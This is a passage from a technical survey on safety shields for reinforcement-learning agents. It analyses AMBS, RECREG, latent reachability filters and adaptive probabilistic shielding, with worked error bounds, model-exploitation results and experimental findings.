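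Predictions are rarely exactly 0 or 10. If the model predicts a collision but not its exact moment, the cost head might give 4, 3 and 3 for three successive states. No single state looks like a definite violation, but the total is close to 10, so the rollout counts as unsafe. A classifier that labelled a state unsafe only when the probability of a violation was above 50% might miss this collision.

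### How strict the published settings are

Goodall and Belardinelli set Δ to 0.1, ε to 0.09 and *m* to 512. An action therefore passes only if the share of safe rollouts is at least

1 − 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.99

Since 0.99 × 512 = 506.88, at least 507 rollouts must be safe. Five unsafe rollouts are acceptable, and six cause an override.

The shield is thus much stricter than a tolerance of 10% suggests. An action with a true risk of 5% meets the safety requirement, but the shield would almost always reject it, because even a perfect model would produce about 26 unsafe rollouts on average. An action with a true risk of 1% would pass about 60% of the time.

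Goodall and Belardinelli chose this strictness to err on the side of safety. If the estimate is within 9 percentage points of the true probability, every action that passes meets the 10% tolerance. The designer could instead subtract ε, so that the shield never rejects an acceptable action. An action would then need only 415 safe rollouts, and the shield could permit one with an estimated risk of almost 19%. "How far the estimated risk can be trusted" explains when the estimate is accurate to within 9 points.

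Each real action requires up to 7,680 simulated steps, 15 for each of the 512 rollouts. This is feasible during training because the model works with compact latent states and does not have to generate images.

### Seeing 30 steps ahead with 15-step rollouts

The conveyor belt from the earlier examples shows why the safety critics matter. If the belt takes 20 steps to carry a robot to the acid, a 15-step rollout ends before the robot gets there. A longer rollout would reach the acid, but its later steps would be less reliable.

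A safety critic learns the cost of being on the belt from many shorter rollouts. Training adjusts its estimate for each state to match the predicted costs over the next few steps plus its own estimate for the state reached after them. States next to the acid get a high estimate first, then states one step further back, and so on along the belt. Eventually the critic estimates a cost of almost 10 for a robot still five steps from the acid, and the rollout that ends there counts as unsafe.

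AMBS trains two safety critics and uses the lower estimate, both in the check and when computing training targets. A critic learns partly from its own estimates, so an overestimate can spread to other states and make the shield block safe actions. Two critics are less likely to overestimate the same state, so taking the minimum limits this problem, but it also makes the shield less cautious. If the critics estimate the cost at 6 and 9.5, the shield uses 6 and accepts the rollout, even if 9.5 is closer to the truth.

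Another head predicts whether a state is a violation. If it is, the critics exclude everything after it, so they count at most one violation per rollout. Without this head, violations at steps 40 and 50 would together add about 17.5 to the cost, and the rollout would fail a 30-step check even though no violation occurs in the first 30 steps.

The critics have a more serious weakness, because they estimate an average cost. Suppose every rollout reaches step 15 safely, but the agent then has a 50% chance of crashing at the next step. An accurate critic would estimate the remaining cost at about 5, which is below 9.17, so all 512 rollouts would count as safe even though half of the real futures end in a crash. A rollout that has been safe so far fails only if the critics' estimate implies that a violation is more than 90% likely. The shield would detect this crash once it came within the 15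 simulated steps, because about half of the rollouts would then contain it. For uncertain dangers, the effective horizon is therefore closer to 15 steps than to 30.

The boundary at 30 steps is also blurred. A guaranteed violation at step 31 adds 9.14 to the cost, only 0.03 less than one at step 30, and a neural network is unlikely to be that precise. The published formula also does not discount the critics' estimate for the steps already simulated so, taken literally, it would reject a rollout heading for a guaranteed violation as late as step 44.

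### The learned backup policy

AMBS trains its backup policy inside the world model, with the same algorithm as the task policy. The backup policy minimises predicted cost and ignores reward. In the shooting game *Assault*, for example, the player loses a life if the gun overheats or if they are hit by a laser. When the task policy is about to overheat the gun, the backup policy should stop firing and keep dodging the lasers. If the designer already has a reliable backup, such as braking in a car, AMBS can use that instead.

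The backup policy's critic is separate from the two safety critics. The safety critics estimate the cost of continuing with the task policy, which the shield checks. The backup policy's critic estimates the cost of following the backup policy, and AMBS uses this critic only for training.

As a result, AMBS never checks whether the backup policy, or any other policy, can prevent a predicted violation. It relies on detecting danger early enough for the backup policy to act, and on the backup policy having learned what to do.

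Checking the task policy can also make the shield intervene too soon. Suppose a submarine has 25 steps of oxygen left and needs 10 to reach the surface. If its task policy has not learned to surface, AMBS should reject every action it proposes, because following that policy leads to a violation within 30 steps. Yet the submarine could keep working for about another 14 steps and still surface in time. As the task policy learns to surface by itself, the shield will start to permit actions it used to reject, although the environment has not changed.

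Early intervention is especially troublesome when the reward lies beyond a hazard. In Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, the task policy may keep steering towards the hazard while the backup policy keeps braking. The remedy is to include safety in the task policy's training ("Training the agent while the shield is still learning").

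### Checking whether the agent can still recover

Several newer methods ask whether the agent could still avoid a violation after the proposed action. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, do this with a latent safety filter. They train a classifier that gives each latent state *z* a margin ℓ(*z*), which is positive if the state is safe and negative if a failure has occurred. A value function *V* then takes the future into account:

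*V*(*z*) = min( ℓ(*z*), max over *a* of E[*V*(*z′*)] )

Here *z′* is the next latent state that the world model predicts, and E is the average over the possible next states. A robot that has just stepped onto the conveyor belt might have a margin of 0.8, because nothing has gone wrong yet. If even its best action leads to a state with a value of −0.2, then *V* is −0.2 and the filter classifies the robot as unable to avoid failure.

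Reinforcement learning inside the world model produces an approximation of *V* and a safety policy trained to keep *V* high. While the robot operates, the filter simulates the proposed action for one step. If the resulting value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, a task simple enough that they could calculate exactly which states were safe. The filter received only images and the car's heading, but it classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a filter given the car's true position and dynamics. Starting from 250 states in which the car could still avoid the obstacle, the image-based safety policy succeeded in 240, and the policy with access to the true position and dynamics succeeded in 246.

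A harder test required a simulated robot arm to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one recorded failure, *V* was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the failure rate from 36% to 20%, and the arm completed the task safely in all the other trials. The researchers also used the same world model with a critic that estimated the discounted risk of a violation. With a risk limit of 0.1, the arm failed in 28% of trials. Lowering the limit to 0.05 reduced failures only to 22%, and the arm never lifted the block in another 70% of trials.

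The filter also worked on a real robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. The arm's policy came from demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it had not learned to avoid spills. The arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 with it. In 3 of those 4, only one sweet fell out. For this task, the researchers replaced Dreamer with DINO-WM, a world model that uses a pre-trained vision network as its encoder. The training data included 150 demonstrations in which the bag spilled, because the filter can protect only against outcomes that the model can predict.

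Because *V* is a margin and not a probability, a designer cannot set the filter to allow a 5% risk and has to choose a threshold by trial and error. In theory, a threshold of zero should be enough, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the real arm to leave room for errors. Averaging over possible next states can also hide a rare disaster. The researchers note that the filter could use the worst of several sampled outcomes instead, which would make it more cautious.

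Nakamura and colleagues' filter needs a new value function for every new kind of failure. The later *AnySafe* (2025) trains a single filter on many possible failures, each represented by an image from the world model's training data. A user can then specify what to avoid by supplying an image while the robot is running.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies the idea of recovery to shielding with an explicit probability. It still uses DreamerV3, but its rollouts take the proposed action and then follow the backup policy instead of the task policy. The shield overrides the action if the share of rollouts with a violation exceeds the permitted risk. The submarine with 25 steps of oxygen could therefore keep working until it had just enough left to surface.

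This interferes less with the task, but it leaves little room for error. If surfacing takes 12 steps and the model predicts 10, the submarine runs out of oxygen. AMBS would have sent it up with 15 steps to spare. RECREG depends more than AMBS on an accurate model and a good backup policy. If the backup policy is untrained and cannot keep the agent safe in the rollouts, the shield rejects even harmless actions.

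RECREG can also enforce rules that depend on past events, which AMBS's formula cannot express directly. In one *Seaquest* experiment, the submarine had to return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. An automaton with 31 states tracks this rule outside the world model and reports a cost when the submarine breaks it. The cost head learns from these reports, so the world model's memory has to retain how long the diver has been aboard. RECREG earned more reward than AMBS in this game while keeping violations low. Goodall and Belardinelli prove RECREG's safety guarantees for environments with finitely many states, and these guarantees carry over to the image version only if the world model is accurate enough.

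When a system has only a few measurements, such as position and speed, another kind of model may work better than a neural world model. The recovery-based shield of Goodall and Belardinelli uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction, so the shield can be more conservative where it has little data. But Gaussian processes work poorly with high-dimensional observations such as images, so shields that rely on a camera still mostly use neural world models.

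## How far the estimated risk can be trusted

A shield that simulates the future can misjudge a risk for two reasons. With too few rollouts, the share that turns out unsafe may differ by chance from the risk in the model (sampling error). The model may also be wrong (model error). Suppose a robot has an 8% chance of falling off a ledge, but its world model has learned a chance of 1%. About 5 of 512 rollouts will end in a fall, or about 10,000 of a million. Both shares are close to 1%, so extra rollouts make the estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to 8%.

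### Sampling error

AMBS estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe for the next *n* steps if it keeps following its task policy. Three quantities are involved:

- μ is the true probability in the real environment.
- μ̂ is the probability in the learned model.
- μ̃ is the share of the *m* rollouts that stay safe.

Sampling error is the gap between μ̃ and μ̂, and model error is the gap between μ̂ and μ. The total error of the estimate is at most their sum.

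The rollouts are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them as it did to the robot's trips along the ledge. To keep the chance of a sampling error of η or more at or below δ, the shield needs

*m* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2η²)

AMBS allows a total error of ε = 0.09. If the model were perfect, sampling could account for all of that error, and the published setting of 512 rollouts would keep the estimated risk within 9 percentage points of the true risk with 99.95% confidence.

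### How a small model error grows

Goodall and Belardinelli measure model error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a robot's real chance of falling at the next step is 3%, the model's estimate is 1%, and the only other outcome is that the robot reaches safe floor, the distance is 0.02.

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, shows how such errors add up. For a safety probability, the argument compares a run of the real environment with a run of the model from the same state. If their distributions over the next state are within α of each other, the random draws can be matched so that both runs move to the same state with probability at least 1 − α. The same holds at each later step while the runs agree, so the chance that they separate within *n* steps is at most *n*α. Runs that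 never separate are either both safe or both unsafe, so μ̂ and μ differ by at most *n*α.

Suppose a robot has a 0.25% chance of falling at each step, but its learned model estimates the chance at 0.1%. The error per step is 0.15 percentage points. Over 30 steps, the true risk of falling is about 7.2% and the estimated risk is 3.0%, a gap of more than 4 points.

The lemma is usually stated for total reward, where errors grow faster because an early mistake changes every later reward. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the standard form, where the error grows with the square of the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the tightest possible version, which grows less than proportionally with the model error. The matching argument can be tightened similarly,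 from *n*α to 1 − (1 − α)^*n*. With α = 0.0015 and 30 steps, this reduces the bound only from 4.5% to 4.4%. With α = 0.1, it reduces the bound from a meaningless 300% to 96%, but a model that inaccurate is of no use to a shield.

### What the published settings guarantee

With a learned model, both kinds of error have to fit within ε. Goodall and Belardinelli give half to each, so η = ε/2 and *n*α may be at most ε/2. The two requirements become

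*m* ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ)

α ≤ ε / (2*n*)

Halving the allowance for sampling error quadruples the number of rollouts needed:

| | Perfect model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance for sampling error | 9 points | 4.5 points |
| Allowance for model error over 30 steps | None needed | 4.5 points |
| Confidence from 512 rollouts | 99.95% | 75% |
| Rollouts needed for 95% confidence | 228 | 911 |
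| Rollouts needed for 99% confidence | 328 | 1,309 |

Goodall and Belardinelli list a failure probability of 1% for their settings. They note that slightly more than 512 rollouts are enough if the bound only has to rule out overestimates of safety, the dangerous kind of error. But with the equal split, 512 rollouts give this one-sided bound about 87% confidence. Reaching 99% with 512 rollouts would require allotting about 6.7 of the 9 points to sampling error, leaving 2.3 for model error.

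Sampling error is a smaller problem than these figures suggest. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for how rare the unsafe rollouts are, and AMBS permits an action only if at most 5 of the 512 are unsafe. Suppose the true risk is just above the 10% tolerance and the model underestimates it by the full 4.5 points, to 5.5%. About 28 rollouts should then be unsafe, and the binomial probability of seeing 5 or fewer is about 1 in 17 million. If a dangerous action gets past the shield with these settings, the cause is almost certainly model error.

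The model must satisfy α ≤ 0.09/60 = 0.0015, which means that in every state, its probability for any event at the next step must be within 0.15 percentage points of the true probability. The theorem in the 2023 paper requires only ε/*n*, or 0.003. The appendix defines total variation with the usual factor of one half, but the last step of the proof drops a factor of 2, so the stricter bound is correct. Goodall and Belardinelli state the condition differently in their 2024 paper, and that version does imply ε/(2*n*).

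### How much data this takes

For environments with a finite number of states, the 2023 paper calculates how often an agent must try an action to learn its effects this accurately by counting. With *k* possible next states and |*A*| actions, the number of tries is

(*k*²/α²) × ln(2|*A*|*k*/δ)

In a grid world with four actions and four possible next states, α = 0.0015 and 95% confidence require trying each action about 46 million times in a single state. A robot taking one step per second would need almost a year and a half for each action. The AMBS agents in the Atari experiments took 10 million steps over their whole training.

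This number is high partly because the proof is loose and would work with half as many tries. But this level of accuracy takes many tries even without a loose proof. Estimating a fair coin's probability of heads to within 0.15 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 430,000 tosses. For a slip with a probability of 1%, the same accuracy and confidence take about 17,000 tries.

Goodall and Belardinelli call the accuracy assumption "quite strong" and suggest that it may only need to hold in states that matter for safety. If so, the agent would need much less data in an environment where most states are far from danger, but it would still need as many tries beside the ledge.

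### Continuous states

Counting is impossible when positions and speeds vary continuously, so the 2024 paper uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between distributions that has a simple formula for many continuous models. The divergence between the real and predicted distributions of the next state must be at most ε²/(2*n*²) in every state, or 0.0000045 with the published settings. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance to at most ε/(2*n*), and the rest of the argument is as before.

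Suppose a robot's next position varies randomly around an average with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the model has learned this spread exactly. The condition then requires the model's average to be within 0.3 millimetres (0.003 standard deviations) of the true average.

Earlier research shows how much data is enough to meet such a condition for some families of models, including linear systems and certain smooth nonlinear ones. No comparable result exists for a neural world model like DreamerV3.

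Both measures also ignore how far apart two states are. If a robot always moves exactly one metre and the model always predicts 1.001 metres, the two distributions do not overlap. The total variation distance is then 1, its maximum, even though the prediction is nearly perfect for most purposes.

Another approach is to measure the error as a distance and estimate how much the dynamics magnify it. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) bounds the loss of reward in this way, using Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a difference in the input can change the output. If each step adds a new error of 1 millimetre and magnifies the existing error by 10%, the total after 30 steps is about 16 centimetres. If each step instead shrinks the existing error by 10%, the total stays below 1 centimetre. This approach suits rewards that change gradually. But a safety label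 changes abruptly at the edge of a ledge, where moving a millimetre can make the robot fall, so the shield would also need a safety margin.

### When the agent sees only images

An Atari agent does not observe the true state of the game, so Goodall and Belardinelli use a belief state, which summarizes everything the agent has observed and done. In DreamerV3, the latent state serves as the belief state. They prove that the error in predicting the next true state is no larger than the error in predicting the next belief state. This follows from the data-processing inequality, by which applying the same processing to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart.

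DreamerV3 already trains its transition predictor to match the output of its encoder, which reduces an upper bound on the error that matters. This is a good reason to use such a model, but it is far from a guarantee, because the theorem assumes that the belief state preserves everything the agent's history reveals about the true state. If the latent state omits an approaching missile, accurate predictions of the latent state give no information about the missile.

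The error can also fall without becoming small enough for the theorem to apply. DreamerV3 uses a technique called free bits, which stops penalising the KL divergence once it falls below a set level, normally 1. The theorem requires a divergence more than 200,000 times smaller than that.

The theorem also assumes that the shield can recognise an unsafe state and that its rollouts cover all *n* steps. AMBS relies on its cost head and safety critics for this, and the bounds don't cover errors in these networks or what happens after the shield rejects an action. The 2024 paper notes that safety after a rejection depends on the backup policy having converged, meaning it has finished learning.

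### A proof that leaves model error out

A shield's safety proof can leave out model error entirely. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) presents a shielding method for several agents moving in the same space. Each agent starts with its own shield. When agents come close together, their shields merge into one that checks their actions jointly, and it splits again when they move apart. Each shield solves the same kind of safety game as a classical shield, but only for the next few steps, and it can use a neural network to predict how the agents will move.

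Xiao and colleagues prove that every action taken under the shield is safe, but their proof assumes that the predicted states are the real ones. They leave the buildup of errors in the learned model outside the paper's scope and list it as a limitation because it could undermine the guarantee.

The experiments suggest that the shield is less reliable when it uses a learned model. With known dynamics, the shielded agents had no collisions in tests with 4, 8 or 12 agents. With a learned model, the safety rate, apparently the share of test steps without a collision, was only "above 90%" with 8 agents. The shield still helped, since the unshielded agents' rate fell further as their number grew. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the researchers also removed the agents' brake action in the second. But a rate near 90% would mean a collision in almost one step out of ten, which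 is hard to call a safety guarantee.

### From one check to a whole run

Even a perfect estimate covers only the next *n* steps. Suppose an agent's risk of a violation is 10% in every window of 30 steps, independently of the other windows. Every check would meet a tolerance of 10%. After 33 windows, or 990 steps, the chance of at least one violation would be

1 − 0.9³³ ≈ 97%

For a car that takes ten steps per second, this is less than two minutes of driving. To keep the risk over the whole run at 10%, the risk per window would have to be about 0.32%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 940 rollouts, all of them safe. The model's total error over 30 steps would also have to be smaller than 0.32 percentage points, or about 0.01 points per step.

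How close a real agent comes to the 97% depends on the kind of danger. AMBS repeats its check at every step, so it can still react to a hazard that becomes visible gradually. For example, a car with a 10% chance of hitting an obstacle three seconds away can still brake a second later, when the collision has become likely. Repeated checks do not help against sudden failures. If a robot has a 0.35% chance of slipping at every step, each 30-step window has a risk of about 10%, and later checks give no warning of the slip.

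Shields computed from a finite model have the same problem if they evaluate each action separately. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent under their shield may reach a state where the guarantee no longer holds. The violation budget described earlier solves this by carrying the remaining risk forward from step to step.

Heck and colleagues keep track of past risk in other ways. In the earlier example, the agent enters one of two rooms at random, each room has a fatal action, and the total risk is limited to 50%. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever it did not go. It therefore permits the fatal action in both rooms, and the total risk can reach 100%. Their pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible wherever it did not go. This keeps the total risk within the limit but blocks the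 fatal action in both rooms, and in the experiments this shield was no more permissive than a classical one.

A third design builds permissions from a log of the agent's choices. It starts by permitting only the safest actions and goes through the log one choice at a time. It adds a permission only if the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. In the example, it permits the fatal action in whichever room appears first in the log. The shield can also learn new permissions while the agent is operating, but it must not use them until the episode ends. If it used them immediately, it would permit the fatal action in whichever room the agent entered.

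With a learned MDP, these caps would hold only in the model, and the model error would accumulate over the whole run instead of over 30 steps.

### When the policy learns the model's mistakes

AMBS trains its task policy to maximize reward inside the same world model that the shield uses, so training can steer the policy toward the model's errors. If the model fails to predict a danger on a shortcut, the shortcut looks both quick and safe. The policy learns to take it, and the shield permits it because its rollouts contain the same mistake. Researchers call this model exploitation, and the earlier example of the ten dangerous paths was a simple case of it.

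If the accuracy condition of the AMBS theorem held in every state, exploitation could add no more than the 4.5 points already allowed for. The danger comes from states where the condition fails, which tend to be states the agent has rarely visited. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* shows why with a second form of the simulation lemma. This form uses the model's average error on the data it learned from, which is much easier to measure than its worst error in any state. But it also adds a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data, so the bound loosens as the policies diverge, even if the measured error is low.

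Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026) prove in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* that the problem is hard to avoid. They call a model exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. If the agent can adjust its action probabilities by arbitrarily small amounts, every model that does not rank all policies correctly is exploitable, apart from degenerate cases such as a model in which all policies earn the same. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not help. The proof shows that some small change to a policy must improve it in the model and make it worse in reality.

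This theorem counts even a negligible reversal, and it does not show that training will find one. A second result is more informative about size. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the model's total variation error is at most *d* per step. Then reversals in which the model and reality each prefer their own favourite by more than *g* are impossible as long as the effective horizon is at most

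*H* = ½ × [1 + *g* + √( (1 − *g*)² + 4*g*/*d* )]

AMBS trains its policies with a discount factor of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. Even if the model met the strict requirement of *d* = 0.0015, the formula would rule out only reversals larger than about 111, out of a maximum return of 333. With an effective horizon of 30 steps, it would rule out reversals larger than about 1.25, out of a maximum of 30. Training over a long horizon therefore leaves far more room for exploitation than a short safety check does, which is an argument for giving the shield a short horizon.

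How strongly a policy favours dangers that the model misses depends on its objective. AMBS's basic task policy maximises only reward, so it exploits a missed danger only if predicting the danger correctly would lower the expected reward, for instance because the episode would end. The backup policy is affected more directly. It minimises predicted cost, so it will favour states where the model underestimates the cost, even if they are unsafe. This matters most for a shield such as RECREG, whose rollouts follow the backup policy and may therefore underestimate the risk.

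The experimental evidence is mixed. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes exploitation as a central concern in reinforcement learning with world models. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual rewards for a policy swinging up a two-part pendulum, and found only small differences over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests the differences were small because the policy planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. But the comparison covered a single task without a shield, and an accurate estimate of average reward doesn't rule out a large error in the estimated probability of a rare accident.

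An agent that keeps learning in the real environment also corrects some of these mistakes. When it takes the shortcut and falls, the fall enters the training data, and the model learns about the danger. This correction requires at least one real violation, and probably several if falls are rare.

### Ensembles

The usual way to detect such mistakes in advance is to train an ensemble, a set of models that learn the same task from different random starting points or different parts of the data. The models should make similar predictions where data are plentiful. If their predictions differ, at least some of them must be wrong, which is a reason to make the shield more cautious.

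Suppose five models estimate the risk of a shortcut at 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 12%. A shield with a 5% limit would permit the shortcut if it used the average, 3.6%, but block it if it used the highest estimate. In 2020, Kidambi and colleagues introduced another option for learning from fixed datasets. Their method treats any transition on which the models disagree strongly as leading to a bad, inescapable state. This discourages a policy trained in such a model from entering situations the data don't cover.

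Ensembles can also show where a model needs correcting. *RENEW* (2026) trained small ensembles on mazes of up to 20 by 20 squares, giving each model 500 recorded transitions. The prediction errors were mostly in areas where the ensemble was uncertain. The researchers then corrected the models with 1,600 preference labels, each indicating the better of two options. Concentrating the labels on the uncertain areas reduced the errors and the uncertainty more than ordinary retraining did.

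Disagreement between the models is a warning sign, but they can also agree and be wrong, because models with the same design and data can all make the same mistake. If no robot in the data walked on a wet floor, all five models may predict with high confidence that wet floors are as safe as dry ones. Training the policy in one model and checking it in another has the same weakness, although it stops the policy from exploiting errors found only in the model it was trained in.

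The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues deals with the problem more thoroughly by using the highest risk consistent with the data, so a policy gains nothing from finding an action whose risk is underestimated. But this requires a list of states and an interval for every transition probability, and a world model that learns from images provides neither.

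## Training the agent while the shield is still learning

A shield that learns from an agent's experience also affects what the agent experiences. If the shield's model overestimates the danger of an action, the shield blocks the action, the agent collects no data about it, and the model stays wrong. If the model underestimates the danger, the agent takes the action, and the resulting accidents provide data that tend to correct the model.

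### How a poor model stays poor

The robot in the earlier example can cross a room beside a ledge, with a 3% risk of falling, or take a safe detour. The limit is 5%, so a shield with the right model would permit the ledge. A robust shield without data cannot exclude a risk close to 100%, so it permits only the detour. After 10,000 crossings, all its data come from the detour. The interval for the ledge's risk is therefore as wide as it was at the start, and the shield still blocks the ledge.

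A neural network can cause the same deadlock if it happens to start by labelling every state unsafe, as in the earlier example from He and colleagues. Those labels keep the agent away from the experience that would correct them.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the deadlock by sampling every action in every state in a simulator before training begins, so their data do not depend on the shield. Galesloot and colleagues use fixed datasets, which do not depend on the shield either, but any gaps in them are permanent. An agent that learns in the real environment can collect the missing data, but someone has to decide how much risk it may take to do so.

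### Switching the shield on gradually

One option is to leave the shield off until its model has had time to improve, a plan that He and colleagues call a shield introduction schedule. In their grid world, where an episode lasts 500 steps, the agent trained without a shield for the first 10 episodes, five of which consisted of random actions. The shield was then active in every third episode until episode 20, in every other episode until episode 30, and in every episode after that. The agent spent about 22 of its first 30 episodes, or 11,000 steps, without the shield.

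The shield also started out lenient, overriding an action only if more than half of the simulated futures were unsafe. This threshold fell steadily to 12.5% during training. On the cliff road, where an episode lasts only 20 steps, the shield stayed off for 60 episodes.

To test the schedule, He and colleagues trained agents with and without it on the fixed grid and compared their rewards over the first 100 episodes, averaging over five agents. Both groups began with similar rewards, but the agents with the schedule then consistently earned more. The comparison covers only reward, so it doesn't show how many extra violations the unprotected episodes caused. Punishing the agent for interventions may also explain part of the difference, because false alarms from an untrained shield then teach it to avoid harmless actions.

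The timing is hard to choose in advance. He et al. wait until the network stops improving, but this does not guarantee that it has been trained on enough data, because the agent may not yet have visited the dangerous parts of the environment.

A designer can also keep the shield always on and adjust its strictness. Jansen and colleagues use a relative risk limit that can change during a run and differ from state to state, so it could start permissive and tighten as the model improves.

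### Judging uncertain actions optimistically

An optimistic shield assesses each action by the lowest risk consistent with the data. For a path the robot has never tried, that risk is zero, so the shield allows it. If the true risk is 3%, the lower end of the interval will probably stay below 5%, and the robot can keep using the path.

If the true risk is 8%, the shield doesn't block the path until the lower end of its 95% Clopper–Pearson interval passes 5%, which takes about 21 falls in 260 trips if falls occur at the expected rate. A robust shield would have prevented all of these falls, but it would also have permanently blocked the path with an acceptable 3% risk.

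Optimism leads to more failures when there are more dangerous actions, since the agent has to learn about each of them separately. A robot with ten such paths could fall 200 times before the shield had blocked them all. That may be acceptable if a fall delays training by a few seconds, but not if the first one destroys the robot.

The methods of Waga and colleagues and of Tappler and colleagues, described earlier, are likewise optimistic about untried actions during training.

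### Adaptive probabilistic shielding

Brorholt and colleagues combine model learning, shield construction and policy training in a single loop, which they call adaptive probabilistic shielding. The designer supplies the graph of possible transitions but not their probabilities. There is no simulator, so accidents during training are real. The agent uses Q-learning, a method based on a table that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state. The loop works as follows:

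1. Before the first episode, and again after every *u* episodes, the program estimates the transition probabilities from all the counts so far and computes a new shield.
2. At each step, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated reward among those the shield permits.
3. With a small probability ε, it instead picks an action at random from the full set, including those the shield would block.
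4. The program records the resulting transition and updates the reward table.

In the standard settings, *u* is 1,000 episodes and ε is 5%. The shield is robust, looks 100 steps ahead and allows a worst-case risk of up to 5%. It uses linearly updating intervals, which learn quickly but give no guarantee with finite data.

Often no action meets the 5% limit, especially at first. The shield then uses the same fallback as the offline shield of Galesloot and colleagues, here with a margin of one percentage point around the safest action.

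The fallback probably makes the first shield much weaker than the word "robust" suggests. Without data, the worst-case risk over 100 steps is close to 100% for almost any action that could eventually lead to an unsafe state. The risks of most of these actions are therefore within one percentage point of each other, and the shield permits them all. This lets the agent collect data in the first 1,000 episodes but gives it little protection.

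The deadlock can return even after some data have arrived, because a robust shield blocks actions with too little data as well as actions proven to be risky. Brorholt and colleagues found that a loop without unshielded exploration could fail for this reason, so they added step 3.

In the ledge example, which has only two routes, a robot with ε at 5% would ignore the shield and take the ledge on 2.5% of its crossings. It would need about 40,000 crossings to make 1,000 ledge trips, the number after which the robust shield allowed the ledge in the earlier example, and it would fall about 30 times.

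The random actions also continue after the shield has learned that an action is dangerous. If half of all trips along the ledge ended in a fall, the robot would still fall on about 1.25% of its crossings throughout training. Brorholt and colleagues suggest favouring actions with little data instead of choosing uniformly, which would avoid some of these needless accidents.

### Five tasks

The researchers tested the method in five small simulated environments. They tried 21 settings and ran each 100 times. After training, they measured the average reward over 1,000 episodes and used a model checker with the true probabilities to calculate the chance of an unsafe episode. The table shows the results for the standard settings.

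| Task | States | What the agent has to do | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Keep a minimum vertical distance from a plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 400 | Walk around a predator to a goal, with more slips towards the predator at close range | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | 400 | Reach goals of different value without falling into holes | 57.05 | 3.6% |
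| Crossroads | 202 | Choose between a safe road and a risky, more rewarding one, each 100 steps long | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | 2,000 | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it | 8.27 | 3.9% |

For comparison, the researchers trained an agent without a shield and another whose shield used the true probabilities. In most tasks, the adaptive shield allowed about as many violations during training as the shield with the true probabilities. The unshielded agents generally committed more, although they were penalised for each one. In crossroads and gravity, the rewards for dangerous behaviour outweighed the penalty, and the unshielded agents were unsafe in 40.1% and 99.2% of episodes after training.

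Results from the gravity task suggest how much reward an agent loses when its shield doesn't know the probabilities. The agent whose shield used the true probabilities earned 19.86, more than twice as much as the adaptive agent, with a similar risk of 4.5%. The unshielded agent earned 30.35 but crashed almost every time.

In the antlion, sinkholes and gravity tasks, rewards dropped after 1,000 episodes, when the first shield based on data took effect. This shield differed greatly from the initial one, and rewards recovered once the agent adapted its policy. After one or two updates, most versions of the shield could usually find an action with a risk below the 5% limit. The aircraft task took longest, because learning how the other plane moves requires many encounters. There the shield mostly relied on its fallback, which helps explain why the final risk of 8.3% exceeded the limit.

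The average error of the learned probabilities fell most at the first update and changed little afterwards. The estimates for transitions on the agent's usual routes kept improving, but those transitions are a small part of the model. The remaining error is not necessarily a weakness, since learning exact probabilities for dangerous actions the agent never needs would cause more accidents.

Brorholt and colleagues also tested the shield with Hoeffding intervals, which do have a guarantee for finite data. But the program recalculates the intervals at every update, and earlier results influence which actions the agent tries next, so the stated 90% confidence does not apply to the whole series of shields. The confidence sequences described earlier would suit this repeated updating better.

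### Why the robust shield was not always safer

In the aircraft task, the optimistic shields produced safer policies than the robust shield, although one would expect the opposite. Brorholt and colleagues attribute this to how the data accumulate. The agent finds an imperfect route early and uses it often, which narrows the intervals along that route. Other routes keep wide intervals and therefore a high worst-case risk, so the robust shield holds the agent to the familiar route even if a safer one exists.

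Suppose a robot has fallen on 80 of 1,000 trips along a familiar path. It has tried a new path only 20 times, without falling, and the new path's true risk is 2%. The 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals are as follows:

| Path | Falls | Interval for the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80 in 1,000 | 6.4–9.9% |
| New | 0 in 20 | 0–16.8% |

Neither path meets the 5% limit in the worst case, so a robust shield uses its fallback and permits only the familiar path. An optimistic shield uses the best-case risks, which are 6.4% for the familiar path and 0% for the new one, so it blocks the familiar path and permits the new one. The robot then collects data showing that the new path is safer.

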